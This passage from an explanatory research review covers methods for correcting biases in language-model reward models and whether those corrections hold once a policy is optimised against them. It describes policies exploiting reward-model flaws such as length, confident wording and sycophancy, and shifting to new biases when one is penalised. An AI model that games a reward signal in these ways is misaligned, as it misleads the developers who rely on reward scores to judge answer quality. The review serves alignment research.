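The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because subtraction is different from projection. Subtraction takes the same amount from every answer, including those without the cue, while projection takes only as much of the cue as each answer contains. In the worked example, subtracting (3, 4) from every activation would lower every score by 5 and leave the padded answer just as far ahead.

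Sparse features also require an autoencoder that suits the model. The available ones came from the base language model and reproduced the reward models' activity well only in the first ten layers. Features chosen on one reward model also transferred imperfectly to others. On the Tulu reward model, features chosen on Skywork raised Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and the overall average from 66.5% to 60.0%.

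Shinoda and colleagues count each cue, such as exclamation marks, in 500 examples and find the reward model's neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with the count. For every new answer, they set those neurons to their median values, so the neurons have the same values for both answers in a pair.

The neuron method had fewer side effects than simpler corrections for length, but it corrected much less. On FsfairX, subtracting a fixed penalty per character raised Hard accuracy from 49.8% to 59.6% and lowered Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 82.4%. Overall accuracy rose from 71.3% to 73.0%, while the neuron method left it almost unchanged at 71.2%. The automatic tuning selected only about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, compared with 21,000 of 1.2 million in GRM, which may explain why FsfairX changed so little. The neuron method also slightly lowered both models' accuracy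 on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs.

**Weights.** Liu and colleagues start with a list of attributes. They train an encoder to measure each one, using natural differences between answers and controlled rewrites. They then find the direction C in which the reward model's activations vary with the attribute, and change the head's weights to

w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C.

At λ = 1, this is the projection described above, with C in place of p. The gain in accuracy depends heavily on the direction. The researchers train the encoder together with a decoder, which converts the encoder's measurements back into activations and so also has a direction for each attribute. Using the decoder's direction raised Hard accuracy by only 0.5 points, compared with 6.2 for C when the method made a single correction. For each attribute, they choose the λ that changes the scores most while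 keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit.

The method then selects which corrections to use on a new dataset without using data on which answers people preferred. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each correction would change the scores. In 89% of trials, it selected the same corrections from 100 unlabelled examples as from the full dataset.

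Combining several corrections raised accuracy by 18.0 points on pairs of chatbot answers where style conflicted with people's preference, and by 6.9 points on a benchmark of known judging biases. The better of two retraining methods gained 4.8 points on the style-conflict pairs and 4.6 on the bias benchmark, but retraining did better than the combined corrections on the bias benchmark for two of the five reward models. The Hard pairs and the style-conflict pairs are also favourable tests, because a correction that went too far and penalised style could score well on both.

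Choosing corrections automatically can select an attribute that is not a bias. If people in a new dataset prefer longer answers because the questions need detail, scores should vary with length. The ranking would still put length near the top, because it measures only how strongly the scores depend on an attribute, not whether they should.

### Why the cue still needs a name

All of these corrections require someone to specify the cue first, either through examples with and without it or through a way to measure it. Liu and colleagues' method chooses between cues, but only those on its list. Only the discovery step looks for unknown biases, so none of the corrections would fix Skywork-V2-8B's preference for redundant spacing until a search had found it.

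Once a bias is found, how easy it is to correct depends on the cue. A program can add or delete spaces without changing an answer's meaning, which gives pairs of answers that differ only in spacing and can be used to calculate a direction. The same reward model's preference for invented content is harder to isolate, because removing a false claim also makes the answer better.

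## Do the corrections hold when a policy is optimised against the reward?

A policy trained against a reward model learns to write more of whatever the model scores too highly, whereas a bird classifier has no influence on the photographs it receives. A correction that works on a fixed benchmark may therefore be applied to very different answers in use.

In *best-of-N selection*, the simplest form of optimisation, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and developers keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a reward model adds up points for quality, length and confident wording, and a correction removes exactly the points for length.

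| Answer | Quality | Length | Confidence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The correction succeeds on a benchmark that contains only A and B, because the model used to score B, the worse answer, higher and now scores A higher. But if the policy also writes answers like C, best-of-3 selection picks B before the correction and C after it. The selected answer's quality falls from 2 to 1, and its confidence rises from 0 to 3.

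*Reward Bias Substitution* calls the distribution of the benchmark's answers the *audit distribution* and that of the optimised policy's answers the *policy distribution*. Its title refers to what happens when correcting one bias shifts the policy towards another. Classifiers show a similar effect when developers suppress only one of two cues.

### A correction as subtraction

Let φ₁, …, φ_K measure features of an answer, such as its length, confidence and sycophancy. A linear regression on the benchmark estimates how much the score r depends on each one:

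r ≈ g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K

The correction for feature i subtracts its estimated contribution:

r′ = r − g_i φ_i

If the regression estimates that reward rises by 0.5 points per 100 words, the correction subtracts 1.5 points from a 300-word answer. Repeating the regression on the same benchmark then gives a coefficient of exactly 0 for length and leaves every other coefficient unchanged. The correction is guaranteed to pass this test, so passing is not evidence that it will hold when a policy is optimised against the reward.

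Policy training usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

With β = 1, scoring one point more than another answer multiplies an answer's relative odds by e, or about 2.7. The outcome therefore depends on which answers the starting policy tends to write.

*Reward Bias Substitution* compares a policy optimised against the corrected score with one optimised against the original, and classifies the result by two changes.

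| True quality | No other listed bias changes | Another listed bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A change in either direction counts, so a length correction that also made answers less sycophantic would be a "contaminated" success, even though few developers would object to it. The result can also depend on the benchmark that supplied g_i. A correction fitted to human judgements may fall in a different cell from one fitted to a language model's judgements.

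### Why benchmark scores cannot separate the outcomes

The paper proves that no score computed on the benchmark can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if developers know the true quality of every benchmark answer. The proof keeps the benchmark, the reward model and the correction fixed and changes only the starting policy.

Let the reward be length + confidence + quality, where only quality matters. On the benchmark the three features are uncorrelated, so the regression gives each a coefficient of 1 and the correction removes length. In the starting policy's answers, each feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1, but length may be correlated with the other two. Removing the reward for length then changes the optimised policy's averages by

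change in confidence = −corr(length, confidence) / β  
change in quality = −corr(length, quality) / β.

A policy rewarded for length also acquires other features that correlate with length in its own writing, and it loses them when the length reward is removed. The table shows four starting policies with β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
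|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the policy's longer answers tend to be more hedged and slightly better, so removing the reward for length makes its answers more confident and slightly worse. The published proof uses a correlation with confidence of +0.5 instead of −0.5, which makes the second bias fall. That still meets the paper's definition of substitution, and the argument works with either sign, but the negative sign better fits the ordinary meaning of "substitution".

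Every benchmark answer has the same features, scores and true quality in all four cases, so every statistic based on them is the same too.

The proof assumes that the starting policy didn't write the benchmark answers, so the benchmark can't show how features occur together in that policy's own answers. If the starting policy had written them and developers knew β, they could estimate the outcome without any training by weighting each answer by e^(r/β). That estimate would become unreliable if optimisation favoured answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

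Benchmarks still have some use despite the theorem. The paper cites a 2025 study by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models and optimised policies against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and its policy's results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

Benchmarks that check only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β, so the policy stays closer to where it started. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, and developers could mistake the resulting change in how strongly the policy is optimised for the removal of a bias. The paper recommends reporting the spread before and after the correction.

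### Measuring the optimised policies

The paper's positive result is that developers can identify the outcome by measuring the average true quality of each optimised policy's answers and the average level of every other listed bias. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since these two quantities define the outcomes.

The test is hard to run in practice because measuring true quality requires a judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases. A result that shows no problem also applies only to the biases on the list. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two starting policies from different model families.

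If quality falls, developers can try subtracting only a fraction of g_i φ_i. If some fraction gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction does, the feature probably carried information about quality.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in real training, the researchers trained a small policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. They used the GRPO algorithm, which generated four answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. They subtracted λ points from each answer's score for every 100 tokens (word fragments), with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and did four training runs with different random seeds at each setting.

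They then asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. The AUC measures how well the stated probability separates correct answers from incorrect ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
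| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The strongest penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became slightly more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this. Training without a penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage. The four runs at λ = 8 varied a lot, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty.

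It is less certain that confidence became a new source of reward for the penalised policies. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so most of the new gap between them came from lost accuracy. The researchers did not test whether confident wording earned these policies more reward. They infer that it did because there is evidence that reward models score direct answers higher than hedged ones, as Fein and colleagues found, and because shorter answers leave less room for hedging. They also didn't measure whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often.

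The size of the penalty matters too. The researchers chose λ in advance instead of estimating how strongly this reward model depends on length. Unpenalised training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because of a 256-token limit during training. The penalty at λ = 4 reversed that growth, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were not statistically clear. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which made answers much shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an excessive penalty than about one that just cancels a bias.

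The result comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. However, the paper cites a similar finding by Yuchun Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a fixed length penalty to three other policies. A GPT-4 judge's ratings still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals. They showed the refusals through examples and did not measure them against an unpenalised policy.

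The training experiment also tracked only a few biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had searched for biases in the same reward model and found that it favoured 10 of 17 candidate features that a language-model judge disliked. The experiment tracked none of these.

Sycophancy was on the list, and there was reason to expect a length penalty to increase it. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, the trained policies showed no significant change in how often they gave in to a challenge. The original model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers, which left limited room for an increase.

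### Two published corrections under best-of-64

*Reward Bias Substitution* also re-tests two published length corrections. Fein and colleagues' projection removes a length direction from the reward model's internal activity. Zeyu Huang and colleagues' 2025 calibration fits a curve to scores and lengths across all prompts and subtracts it.

Fein and colleagues had warned that corrections based on such overall statistics may not carry over to best-of-N, where an answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a simple question has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and a complex question has answers of 500 and 600 words that both score 5. Length makes no difference to the score within either question, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.9 points per 100 words. Subtracting that trend makes the longer answer to each question score about 0.9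 points lower than the shorter one, so the correction creates a bias against length.

In the re-test, a small policy wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models picked one answer with the corrections and one without. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the calibration reduced the average size of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the correlation among answers to the same prompt rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

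The table gives this within-prompt correlation for each reward model. A win rate above 50% means that an automatic judge, which adjusts for length, preferred the answers chosen with the correction.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, projection | Correlation, calibration | Win rate, projection | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
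| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The projection brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models and improved the selected answers for four. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation almost disappeared, but the win rate was the lowest in the table. The calibration gave Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the strongest bias against length, yet its win rate was slightly above 50%. Even the within-prompt correlation therefore poorly predicts whether a correction improves the selected answers.

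On school mathematics problems, the calibration lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 3.6 points. The projection raised it to 62.8%, almost entirely because DeBERTa gained 3.6 points.

Most of these effects are small, and the automatic judge's adjustment for length is imperfect. In another study, telling one model to write longer or shorter answers moved its length-adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%. Three of the re-test's five authors also helped develop the projection, and the re-test used the calibration at its default strength. Huang and colleagues had reported better results for their calibration method, with win rates 7 to 9.5 points higher for policies trained on calibrated rewards than for those trained on uncalibrated ones. The re-test measured only length bias, so it can't show whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection.

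### Policies optimised after the cue was designed out

Some researchers have changed the reward model's training data or architecture and then evaluated a policy optimised against it. Srivastava and colleagues did this with Crome, which trains the reward model on answers edited to change their quality and on pairs of irrelevant answers labelled as ties. Gemma 2 9B generated N answers to each of 2,985 RewardBench prompts. Crome and a standard reward model each selected one answer per prompt, and GPT-4 compared the two.

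| N | Crome's choice better | Standard choice better | Tie | Crome's share, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome's lead grows from 14 to 23 points as N increases, which Srivastava and colleagues take as evidence that it resists rare cues that appear only among many answers. But ties also become less common, probably because two reward models choose the same answer less often from a larger set. Excluding ties, Crome wins about two thirds of comparisons at every N, so its advantage stays about the same under stronger selection. The results against RRM, the earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other prompts, are almost identical.

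Selecting responses with Crome also gave more correct answers to school mathematics problems and let fewer harmful requests succeed. A safer reward model is likely to increase refusals of harmless requests, but *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a rise of only 0.1 to 0.7 points over the standard reward model.

That paper also collects results from full policy training, including those from a 2026 study by Hyeonji Kim and colleagues. They added edited preference pairs to separate length from content and built their own version of ODIN, which splits the reward into length and quality scores. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval for policies trained with each reward model. Crome and RRM were both tested with Gemma 2 9B but against different baselines, so their rows are not directly comparable. The last two rows come from the same study and share a baseline and a starting policy,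 OpenLLaMA-3B.

| Method | Standard reward model | Changed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Crome | 52.4% | 59.9% |
| RRM | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Kim and colleagues' edited pairs | 19.0% | 37.2% |
| ODIN, as rebuilt by Kim and colleagues | 19.0% | 12.2% |

The policies in the first three rows also wrote shorter answers. The ODIN result may reflect a failed reconstruction, since that policy scored below its starting point of 17.0%. The ODIN paper reported better answers than standard training at the same length.

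Balancing the preference data by length produced a worse policy in a 2025 test by Yuyan Bu and colleagues. A GPT-4o judge preferred that policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 45%. Its answers shrank from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125 afterwards. In a study by Prasann Singhal and colleagues (2024), the policy trained after balancing won 57% of comparisons on one dataset and 44% on another. Changing the data before training therefore does not guarantee a better policy, although the methods that added edited or mismatched answers did much better than balancing.

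### What 30 published corrections measured

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning, including work on all four methods in the table. None reports enough evidence to show a successful mitigation under the paper's definition.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| The policy improved, but the work did not measure enough other biases | 12 |
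| The work did not isolate or measure the effect on the policy's quality | 13 |

For two of the five works in the first row, the evidence of harm comes from the best-of-64 re-test, not the original papers. The twelve works in the second row include Crome, RRM and ODIN. Their improvements still count, because a policy that writes better answers is useful even if one of its minor biases has shifted.

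The standard is also demanding, because it requires a stated list of biases, measurements of each on the optimised policy, and no detectable change in any except the target. A large enough study would probably detect some change in almost any feature, so developers would have to decide how much change is acceptable. But at least one of the missing measurements matters. Penalising length is likely to discourage hedging, and none of the 30 works measured how confident the optimised policy's answers were.
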